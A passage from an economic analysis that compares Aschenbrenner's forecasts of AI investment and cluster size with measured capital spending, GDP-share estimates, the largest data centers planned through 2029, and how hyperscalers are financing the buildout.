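The trend is the weak point of the estimate because nobody can observe what businesses would have spent on computers without AI. If companies have put off replacing office computers to pay for AI servers, the true trend is lower and the estimate for AI is too small. If spending on ordinary computing has grown faster than before, the estimate is too large. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, point out that such estimates become less reliable over time, as other changes affect computer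 spending. Epoch AI's estimate does have some support, because computer investment since mid-2023 has risen closely in step with both net imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers.

Both the investment and GDP are in current dollars, so higher prices raise the measured share even when companies get no more equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that prices have climbed for memory chips and other direct inputs to data centers. Some of the increase in AI's share of GDP therefore reflects scarcity. Current dollars are the right measure for an affordability argument, because buyers have to pay the higher prices.

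### Why the two estimates differ

Much of the gap between 2.2 percent and 0.8 percent arises because the first figure covers the full year and the second covers only the first quarter, before most of the year's increase. The four companies' first-quarter capex was about $530 billion at an annual rate, or 1.7 percent of GDP. If about 70 percent of that was spent in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers, the share falls to 1.2 percent.

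| Measure | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Four companies' guidance for all of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Their capex in the first quarter, at an annual rate | 1.7% |
| American part of that capex, at 70% | 1.2% |
| Epoch AI's estimate for AI in the first quarter | 0.8% |

Spending unrelated to AI accounts for most of the remaining difference. Amazon is the clearest case because it spends so much on warehouses and delivery. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the property and equipment on its books at the end of 2025. More of its newer spending goes to computing, and its cloud division accounted for about 65 percent of its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026.

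Even cloud companies don't use all their servers for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) think that conventional services such as web hosting and databases probably still bring in most cloud revenue. Epoch AI's trend is meant to filter out spending on servers that companies would have bought for such services anyway.

Leases have the opposite effect because they can keep AI data centers out of the capex of the companies that use them. Meta owns 20 percent of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. It has committed to invest about $8 billion for its share and will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. The other $33 billion doesn't appear in Meta's capex, but construction and equipment at those sites count as American investment no matter who owns them. As leasing spreads, company capex will understate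 the buildout by more.

The four-company total also leaves out other builders. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, adds Oracle and SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, and finds that the six companies' combined capex reached an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter, about 3 percent of GDP. Klein expects OpenAI and Anthropic to become significant direct buyers of data center equipment too. They now mostly rent computing power, so adding their rental bills to the hyperscalers' capex would count the same chips twice.

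Other builders and leased sites raise the national-accounts estimate, so the four companies' non-AI spending in the United States must exceed the remaining gap of 0.4 percentage points.

Differences in accounting years can also distort comparisons between company totals. Carpinelli and colleagues count eight companies for 2024, twice as many as Fitzgerald, but their total is slightly smaller, at $245 billion. They use each company's fiscal year, and Microsoft's ends in June. When spending is rising this fast, a year that ends six months earlier gives a much lower figure.

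The AI part has grown quickly, according to a later estimate from the national accounts. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) also measures investment above its 2015–2022 trend, which reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. His method differs slightly from Epoch AI's because he uses BEA's whole category for communications equipment. Still, the two estimates are similar shares of company spending. Furman's figure is a little over 70 percent of the American part of the four companies' capex, which was about 1.8 percent of GDP in the third quarter. Epoch AI's figure for the first quarter was a little under 70 percent.

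Furman also puts total American investment in computers, communications equipment and data centers at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. The four companies' third-quarter capex comes to the same amount at an annual rate, but this is a coincidence because the two figures cover different spending. Furman's total covers all businesses in the United States, including their laptops and telephone equipment, and excludes what the four companies build abroad. Klein gets the same 2.5 percent from official data and notes that this kind of investment averaged 1.3 percent of GDP between 2009 and 2024, so roughly half of the current total is normal.

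Broader categories give still higher shares. Carpinelli and colleagues use all investment in information processing equipment and software, about 4 percent of GDP. That is too broad to measure the AI buildout, especially because Klein finds that business investment in software has grown no faster since ChatGPT's release than before.

### Why imported chips add little to GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $75 million on imported servers, investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $75 million. GDP rises by only $25 million, because the servers are part of another country's output.

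Furman assumes that imports make up close to 90 percent of the extra spending on computers, 80 percent of that on communications equipment and 10 percent of that on construction, or 75 percent overall. Of the 1.3 percent of GDP that companies spend above trend, about 1 percentage point therefore goes to imports and the remaining 0.3 to American producers.

He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, to estimate how this extra investment affected the rest of the economy. In the model, GDP in the third quarter was about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the buildout, and unemployment was about 0.1 percentage point lower. These are total effects since the boom began in mid-2024, not additions to each year's growth. Including the rise in stock prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, doubles the effect on GDP to about 0.6 percent.

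The size of the import correction is uncertain. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026), an analysis by Federal Reserve staff, puts the import share of high-tech equipment at almost 100 percent, or about 60 percent after subtracting American exports of it. If 60 percent applied to the whole buildout, American producers would receive about 0.5 percent of GDP instead of 0.3 percent. Furman thinks the trade data could support an import share above his 75 percent, which would make the effect on GDP even smaller.

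Nvidia makes this even harder to measure because it designs its chips in the United States, but companies in Asia make them and assemble many of the servers. So the price of an imported server includes some of Nvidia's profit. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may understate the American contribution if they don't record all of this income as an export of services.

In the first quarter of 2025, investment in computing equipment and software contributed more than 1 percentage point to annualized GDP growth before Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports, and about 0.3 points afterward. Computer imports rose at an annual rate of 236 percent that quarter. After subtracting imports, the contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 points in the third. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in those three quarters, so claims that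 AI investment accounted for nearly all American growth in 2025 were wrong.

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP growth in the third quarter as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. This comparison leaves out the construction of data centers and power plants. Fortune (2026) reported that imports of AI-related products had grown 73 percent since 2023, compared with 3 percent for all other imports.

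Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. The AI buildout may have caused part of this decline by pushing up interest rates, but factory and office construction could also have fallen for other reasons.

The Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent share of GDP measures what the government spent, so to judge affordability, it should be compared with what companies spend on the AI buildout, including on imported servers. Furman's estimate of a 0.3 percent effect on GDP subtracts imports and is more useful for judging how much the economy would lose if the buildout stopped. Subtracting imports would hardly change the Manhattan Project's share. Special materials, mostly uranium, made up only about 5 percent of the project's cost, so even if all of that money had gone abroad, the share would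 still round to 0.4 percent.

### How the forecast of total AI investment has held up

None of these measures is an exact test of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He forecast worldwide investment, while the national accounts cover one country and the four companies' capital spending includes things other than AI.

Judged by company capex, his $500 billion for 2026 was too low. The four companies alone plan to spend nearly one and a half times that amount, and TrendForce's nine companies plan to spend nearly twice that amount. The four companies' AI spending would be below $500 billion only if more than 30 percent of their capex were unrelated to AI. That is possible, given Amazon's warehouses and the conventional cloud business, but the total would still exclude every other company. Another way to remove ordinary spending is to subtract what companies spent before the boom. Van Nieuwerburgh expects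 the four and Oracle to spend over $800 billion in 2026, and subtracting the $97 billion they spent in 2020 leaves more than $700 billion.

The comparison is less favorable to Aschenbrenner's forecast when it is based on growth. He put AI investment at $150 billion in 2024, when the four companies' total capex was about $250 billion, so he was evidently counting something narrower. He forecast that AI investment would grow 3.3-fold by 2026, while the four companies' capex is on course to grow 2.9-fold. At that rate, his $150 billion would become about $440 billion, but AI has probably taken up a growing fraction of their capex, which would bring the figure closer to $500 billion.

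The national accounts also give a result close to the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that investment above trend was 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter. Furman estimates that it was 1.3 percent in the third and expects it to reach 1.6 percent by the end of the year. Filling in the second quarter gives an average for the year of about 1.2 percent, or $390 billion. If the United States accounts for 70 percent of AI investment worldwide, as it does for the hyperscalers, the world total in 2026 will be about $550 billion. The 70 percent is a rough assumption, since it leaves out what Chinese companies spend at home.

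The forecast for 2026 was good, and may have been somewhat low. It was also fairly bold in 2024, when the four companies together were spending only $250 billion in total.

His figure of $1 trillion for 2027 is still untested but looks plausible. If Fitzgerald is right about next year, four companies alone will spend that much, though not all of it on AI. The narrower measure may fall slightly short. In one of Furman's scenarios, investment above trend keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, and would average between 1.8 and 1.9 percent of GDP in 2027. That is about $640 billion in the United States and, on the same 70 percent assumption, $900 billion worldwide.

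Aschenbrenner's forecast was much higher for later years, at $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American buildout to be larger relative to the economy than the railroad or telecom booms. He projects that it will total $10.3 trillion over the eight years from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. Aschenbrenner's worldwide figure for 2030 alone is nearly four-fifths of that total. His success in forecasting 2026 is therefore weak evidence that his 2030 figure will prove right.

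Aschenbrenner also got his 3 percent for 2027 by dividing worldwide investment by American GDP. If 70 percent of the trillion dollars goes to sites in the United States, that spending is about 2 percent of American GDP. The whole trillion is about 0.9 percent of world GDP. Correcting the mismatch helps his argument, because the investment is easier to afford than his figure suggested. But even 2 percent is about five times the peak-year share of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

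The 2.2 percent figure for the four companies has the same mismatch. The table below shows quarterly spending at an annual rate, and the amounts for the historical programs are their peak-year shares of GDP multiplied by 2026 GDP.

| Measure | Source | Period | Amount per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide capex of six companies | Klein | Third quarter of 2026 | $1 trillion | 3.0% |
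| Worldwide capex of four companies | Fitzgerald | Third quarter of 2026 | $840 billion | 2.5% |
| US investment in computers, communications equipment and data centers | Furman | Third quarter of 2026 | $840 billion | 2.5% |
| Worldwide capex guidance of four companies | Fitzgerald | 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.2% |
| American part of that guidance, at 70% | Calculation | 2026 | $510 billion | 1.6% |
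| All US computing infrastructure | Epoch AI | First quarter of 2026 | $480 billion | 1.5% |
| US data center investment above trend | Furman | Third quarter of 2026 | $430 billion | 1.3% |
| AI-related US investment | Epoch AI | First quarter of 2026 | $255 billion | 0.8% |
| All of NASA, peak year | Office of Management and Budget series | Fiscal 1966 | $230–260 billion | 0.7–0.8% |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year | Stine | 1944 or fiscal 1966 | $130 billion | 0.4% |
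| Increase in US GDP due to the buildout | Furman | Third quarter of 2026 | $100 billion | 0.3% |

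## How close the largest single cluster has come

The world's largest AI site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has cost roughly $47 billion, about a twentieth of a trillion dollars. It belongs to SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI. The site is somewhat larger than Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026, but the sites companies plan to finish by 2028 fall well short of his forecast for that year.

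No single site has yet matched the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. Colossus 2 grew from about $9 billion in January 2026 to $47 billion in November. That $38 billion increase is 0.12 percent of American GDP, less than a third of the Manhattan Project's peak-year share. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together plan to spend almost twenty times as much in the same year.

### How the money is divided

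Technology companies spend their money separately rather than pooling it to build one machine. By the end of 2025 they had bought chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Between 12 million and 16 million of these were running, depending on how long installation takes. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of that.

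| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | somewhat under 2 million | slightly under half of Google's working chips |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta's AI lab | roughly 1 million | about half of what Meta owned |
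| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | the two Colossus sites and some smaller ones |

The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain because both companies also use AI chips for other work. About half of Google's chips go to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its own to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. Besides these five developers, likely users include smaller AI companies and people who run models that anyone can download.

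Each developer also spreads its chips over several sites. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had 255,000 H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of OpenAI's total. The world's largest site at the time, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 471,000. That was 3 or 4 percent of the chips running worldwide.

Even a single site may have several users. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic, the coding-tool maker Cursor and SpaceX's AI lab. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and all of the older Colossus 1. Developers also need chips for experiments and serving customers, so the largest training run may use only a fraction of the largest site.

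The leading developers' share of the world's chips is growing, as Aschenbrenner expected. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the total, and they and the world keep growing at those rates, they will have about 40 percent in two and a half years and 80 percent in five. After that they could grow only about as fast as the whole industry. To keep quadrupling, they would need worldwide capital spending on AI to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

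A developer can have a larger share without building a larger site. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since arranged to use the 900-megawatt site next door.

### The largest sites in late 2026

The sizes in this table come from Epoch AI's ranking at the end of November. IT power covers only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent. Costs marked "about" are calculated from IT power at $38 billion per gigawatt.

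| Site | User | H100-equivalents | IT power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | about $47 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | about $26 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | about $24 billion |
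| *2024 forecast for 2026* | | *1,000,000* | *1,000 MW in total* | *tens of billions* |

Abilene matches Aschenbrenner's forecast almost exactly. It needs about 1 gigawatt with overhead, and Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for the finished site was also about 1 gigawatt, at $32 billion. Colossus 2 has nearly 50 percent more computing power than he forecast. His figure for 2024 was also accurate, though he wrote it only a few months before xAI opened Colossus 1 with 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024.

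Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks the construction of eight buildings, each with 103 megawatts of IT power and the computing power of about 127,000 H100s, so a single building exceeds the largest cluster of 2024 in computing power. Workers began clearing land in May 2024, the first building opened in September 2025, and the last two probably opened in November 2026.

These figures are estimates, based mostly on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures for Colossus 2 are probably more accurate than most, because SpaceX gave chip counts in a regulatory filing. Meta's Prometheus is harder to assess because it combines tents, rented space and ordinary data centers. In April, Epoch AI's *Changelog*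 lowered the site's expected final size from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert explained that some of the buildings weren't for AI.

The costs are even less certain than the sizes. Every published cost comes to about $38 billion per gigawatt, so these figures are power estimates multiplied by a standard price. On this estimate, New Carlisle cost about $48,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $31,000 at Abilene, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips deliver less computing power per watt. But Amazon designs those chips and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin, so it may have spent less than the estimated $39 billion.

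### Plans for 2027 to 2029

No planned site comes close to the 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 gigawatts that Aschenbrenner forecast for 2028.

| Site | Expected date | H100-equivalents | IT power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | early 2027 | 1.8 million | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa (probably for Meta) | late 2027 | 2.3 million | 1,133 MW | $42.9 billion |
| New Carlisle | early 2028 | 1.7 million | 1,925 MW | $72.9 billion |
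| Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2028 | 4.5 million | 2,263 MW | $85.7 billion |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | late 2028 | 3.6 million | 1,400 MW | $53.0 billion |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | end of 2028 | 2.8 million | 1,117 MW | $42.3 billion |
| Hyperion | end of 2029 | 5.2 million | 2,064 MW | $78.2 billion |

The largest cluster planned for 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which OpenAI will probably use as well. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that it will have less than half the computing power in the forecast and, even counting overhead, use about a third of the electricity. Its cost is a little over half of the $150 billion that Aschenbrenner's assumptions imply for that year.

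Published costs for Meta's Hyperion vary much more than those for other sites. Meta announced in July that it would expand the site to 5 gigawatts for more than $50 billion (Quartz, 2026), while The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* gives over $200 billion for the same capacity. Meta's figure probably leaves out the chips, because it works out to only about $10 billion per gigawatt, roughly the cost of the buildings, power and cooling without servers. With chips, 5 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's standard price. That loosely meets the forecast's "hundreds of billions", but Meta doesn't expect to finish until 2030.

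### When one site would cost a trillion dollars

If computing power at the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year, and price-performance improves by 35 percent a year, the site's cost grows by 3.3 ÷ 1.35, or about 2.4-fold a year. Colossus 2 has to become about 21 times more expensive to reach $1 trillion:

years = log(1,000 ÷ 47) ÷ log(2.44) = 3.4

This gives a completion date of spring 2030 and a site of about 87 million H100-equivalents. Both are close to Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2030. Because the cost grows 2.4-fold a year, the builders would have to spend more than half of it, about $590 billion, in the year before completion. That would be about 1.5 percent of GDP, nearly four times the Manhattan Project's peak-year share.

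The date depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI fitted the trend to only ten record-holding sites, then randomly varied their sizes and dates to see how much errors might matter. The fitted growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. The table starts each calculation from Colossus 2 at $47 billion.

| Assumption | Cost growth per year | Date for $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows 5.1-fold a year | 3.8-fold | early 2029 |
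| Computing power grows 3.3-fold a year | 2.4-fold | spring 2030 |
| Power capacity keeps doubling every ten months | 2.3-fold | summer 2030 |
| Hardware costs follow their 2019–2025 trend | 1.9-fold | late 2031 |
| Computing power grows 2.3-fold a year | 1.7-fold | summer 2032 |
| Costs grow as planned sites imply to May 2028 | 1.5-fold | 2034 |

The third row uses a constant price per gigawatt and a power record that doubles every ten months, the rate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It requires no assumption about price-performance, and its date is only a few months later than the main extrapolation's. The fourth row uses the growth rate from Pilz and colleagues, whose own extrapolation was lower still. They projected that the leading system of June 2030 would have two million chips, draw 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion in hardware.

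The last row is probably the most informative because it reflects what companies are building. On the seven-month trend, the largest site would have more than 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 and more than 8 million in May 2028, but the largest sites planned for those dates have 2.3 million and 4.5 million. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Cedar Rapids and Hyperion to bring the record back to the trend around the start of 2028. Epoch AI has since cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million in its *AI data centers updates*, and Hyperion's first phase has slipped by a year.

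These plans may understate growth somewhat, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started. SpaceX took 16 months to take Colossus 2 from land clearing to 946 megawatts, so a company could start a large site in early 2027 and open it by the middle of 2028. The list for 2029 is almost certainly incomplete.

### Why longer lead times would delay it

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in computing power would slow as projects became larger. Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once without knowing the return. They prefer to fund one expansion, see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Each expansion takes longer than the last because larger projects depend on slower kinds of construction.

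| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Major upgrades to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

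Lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. Without delays, that computing power would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, but the delay is five years rather than two because the delays accumulate. Suppose the first 2.2-fold expansion takes a year. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of an order of magnitude, so each later expansion takes about four months longer than the one before. The stock grows to $33 billion after one year, $73 billion after 2.3 years, $160 billion after 4.0, $350 billion after 6.1 and $770 billion after 8.4. It passes $1 trillion after 9.3 years, in early 2035. If every expansion took one year,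 the stock would pass $1 trillion after only 5.3 years.

The lead time might grow more slowly than this. Epoch AI thought it plausible that the lead time would grow by only four months with each tenfold increase, which would bring the date forward to 2032. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and better forecasts of what a model will earn could let investors commit sooner. A government determined to build quickly could pay to shorten some of the waits.

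The starting figure of $15 billion also looks too low. It is close to what OpenAI was paying each year to rent computing power, whereas the 1.9 gigawatts it used at the end of 2025 would have cost between $55 billion and $70 billion to build. On the schedule above, OpenAI would not have had computing power worth that much until late 2027. Correcting the starting figure brings the trillion-dollar date forward by about two years, to 2033.

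OpenAI's growth hasn't slowed yet either. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would put it almost three years ahead of the schedule. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies could build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less, so the estimate of two to three years for a very large data center was also too long for the fastest builders.

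Hyperion is better evidence for the argument. Meta began clearing land in December 2024 and had completed three buildings by September 2026, with several others well advanced. But Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects no working capacity until the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy expects to finish two gas plants with a combined 1,508 megawatts. A third gas plant, due in 2029, will supply the rest. The buildings will therefore wait about two years for electricity. SpaceX avoided this delay at Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, but that would be much harder for a site twenty times as large.

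At $38 billion per gigawatt, a trillion-dollar site would need 26 gigawatts for its computing equipment alone. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts combined. Chip supply could also cause delays, since a factory that takes four or five years to build would need to be under way already to supply a site in spring 2030. TSMC is expanding anyway, but one developer would have to outbid the rest of the industry for most of the new output.

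If each 2.4-fold expansion of the largest site takes longer in the same way, the date moves from spring 2030 to around the end of 2031, still earlier than the 2034 implied by the planned sites. A trillion-dollar site by 2030 now looks unlikely, because it would need to be about five times the size of a 5-gigawatt Hyperion, and no company has announced one that large.

### What counts as one cluster

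These dates assume that a cluster has to be in one place. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. It therefore counts Microsoft's 900-megawatt site next to OpenAI's in Abilene as a separate data center.

Some companies already describe several distant campuses as one system. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Amazon's Project Rainier had a million Trainium2 chips across three states. New Carlisle, its largest campus, had about half of them. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* groups Google's campuses around Omaha and those around Columbus, Ohio, and ranks the two groups first and second in the world. Epoch AI lists those campuses individually, and none is among its five largest.

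Running a finished model across many sites is easy because each request can go to a different one. Training is harder to split up because the chips have to exchange results as they work. Epoch AI notes that training across campuses is uncommon, though developers have demonstrated it with smaller models. If this also works for the largest models, companies have much less reason to build one enormous site. OpenAI's decision to move capacity away from Abilene suggests the company doesn't think it needs one.

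Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2028 looks much more accurate for several sites combined. By the end of that year, Abilene, Shackelford and the two Fairwater sites would have about 9.9 million H100-equivalents and would have cost about $194 billion. Those figures match his 2028 row in size and cost, although the sites would need 6 to 8 gigawatts rather than 10. The combined total is the most OpenAI could use there, since Microsoft will want part of both Fairwater sites.

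The loosest definition of a cluster counts everything a developer uses, which is what Epoch AI meant by a trillion-dollar cluster in the lead-time argument. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, the equipment and buildings would cost between $350 billion and $450 billion. Another year of similar growth would bring the total to about a trillion dollars at the end of 2028. But much of that capacity would serve customers, and Aschenbrenner forecast a cluster that trains a model.

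## Who pays, and what could stop the spending

Unlike the Manhattan Project and Apollo, companies that build AI clusters have to earn back what they spend. Building the clusters now takes nearly all the cash their businesses bring in. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had about $62 billion left after capital expenditure over the twelve months to September 2026, 70 percent less than a year earlier. To keep raising their spending, they need more revenue or outside funding.

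The American government has compared its AI effort, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project, but its funding is far smaller. The Senate's draft budget for fiscal 2027 would give the mission about 0.0014 percent of GDP.

### Threat, goal and customer

Stine warned lawmakers that the Manhattan Project and Apollo might be of limited use as models for energy research. Besides funding, she looked at the threat people perceived, how clear the goal was, and who would use the technology. The last two rows of this table apply her criteria to AI.

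| Program | Perceived threat | Goal | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A German atomic bomb | Build a bomb | The government |
| Apollo | Soviet dominance in space | Land people on the Moon and return them | The government |
| Federal energy research | High prices and insecure oil supplies | Several, sometimes in conflict | Private buyers |
| Company AI clusters | Commercial rivals | Better models and more sales | Businesses and consumers |
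| Genesis Mission | Foreign rivals in AI | 26 separate challenges | Scientists and government agencies |

The government was the customer for both the bomb and the Moon landing, so neither project needed private buyers. Energy research had to produce things at a price private buyers would pay. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that backed fuel projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. AI companies face a similar danger if competition pushes the price of their services below the cost of the computing.

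AI clusters look much more like energy research than like the Manhattan Project or Apollo in their goal and customer. The threat driving the spending is harder to classify. A company that buys too little computing can lose its customers to a rival, and that risk may push it to spend as urgently as a government at war. But Germany's surrender and the first Moon landing each removed much of the original threat, while commercial competition has no such end point.

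Congress also paid for the bomb in a way that no company could copy. The Secretary of War discouraged members who asked about the project from pursuing their questions or visiting its sites. In February 1944, more than a year after work began, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check", though they knew almost nothing about the project. They could do this because the public supported the war and the bomb was a small part of the war's cost. Spending on the project peaked that year.

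A listed company must publish its accounts every quarter, and shareholders who dislike them can sell. It needs paying customers, cash from its other businesses, lenders, and patient investors rather than political will.

### Revenue against the forecast

Aschenbrenner thought a company such as Google or Microsoft might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by around mid-2026. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) put Microsoft's AI business at an annual rate of $37 billion in June, up 123 percent.

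Anthropic came closest among the companies with published figures. By May 2026 its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, about five times its level at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). OpenAI had passed $25 billion by February. Together with Microsoft's AI revenue, these figures add up to more than $100 billion, but they are from different months and probably overlap, because Microsoft earns some of its AI revenue by renting computing power to OpenAI.

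Aschenbrenner's assumption that AI revenue would double every six months held up better than his date. On that path, OpenAI's revenue would have risen from $2 billion in February 2024 to $32 billion two years later, not far above the actual figure. Growth has slowed since. Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged from two months earlier. Doubling every six months would have brought it to about $90 billion.

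Revenue has grown very fast, but not as fast as the forecast required, while capital expenditure has matched or exceeded the forecast. Other sources of money have to cover the gap.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask what the companies must expect from AI to spend this much. They estimate that capital expenditure by the four companies and Oracle will rise from $381 billion in 2025 to $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. For the last dollar of that investment to break even, productivity in the AI sector has to rise about 2.7-fold. In their most cautious scenario, this alone adds 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. They write that the firms "risk bankruptcy" if profits don't grow to match the investment.

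The method shows what a rational company would have to believe, but not whether that belief is right. Telecom companies in the late 1990s also invested as if profits were about to soar, and by this reasoning their spending would have been evidence of a boom that never arrived. Wachter and Wachter estimate that telecom investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP, and they expect the five companies' investment to reach 2.4 percent in 2026.

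### When spending outgrows cash flow

Free cash flow is the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital expenditure. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Most of the fall came in the last quarter, when the twelve-month total dropped from $151 billion. Another quarterly drop that large would make it negative.

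Epoch AI had predicted roughly this in June 2026. It fitted growth trends to the quarterly accounts of the four companies and Oracle from the spring of 2023 to early 2026. Cash from operations was growing by about 23 percent a year and cash capital expenditure by about 70 percent. At those rates, capital expenditure would overtake cash from operations in about the third quarter of 2026. The table compares Epoch AI's predicted date for each company with what happened that quarter.

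| Company | Date when the trends cross | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | before June 2026 | not in Fitzgerald's count |
| Amazon | mid-2026 | negative |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | –$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | negative |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | positive |

Alphabet and Meta went negative earlier than their trends implied. But one quarter is weak evidence, and Alphabet's result included a European fine and the cost of stocking up on chips to sell to other companies.

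Once capital spending overtakes income, the gap widens quickly. Suppose a company earns $100 and spends $100 on capital equipment one year. At the growth rates Epoch AI found, it would need $47 in outside money the next year and $138 the year after. Without outside money or savings, its spending could grow only as fast as its income, at 23 percent a year. At that pace, a site like Colossus 2, which has cost about $47 billion, would take nearly fifteen years to reach a trillion dollars. The owner could get there sooner by putting a larger share of its budget into one site, but not by 2030 without outside money or much faster income growth.

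All five hyperscalers were still profitable in mid-2026, and The Decoder notes that all except Oracle had large cash reserves. Accountants spread the cost of a server over its working life, so buying one with cash uses up the money immediately but reduces profits only gradually. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30 percent to $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, but its free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, The Next Web (2026) reported.

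### Borrowed money and investors' patience

The five hyperscalers raised $255 billion from investors in the first months of 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). That is about a third of their planned spending for the year. The total includes both bonds and new shares, and Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. Selling shares is safer for a company than borrowing because it doesn't have to repay the money, but it dilutes existing shareholders' stakes.

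Younger companies can't raise money as easily on their own credit. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI traced how it still got nearly that much in debt financing.

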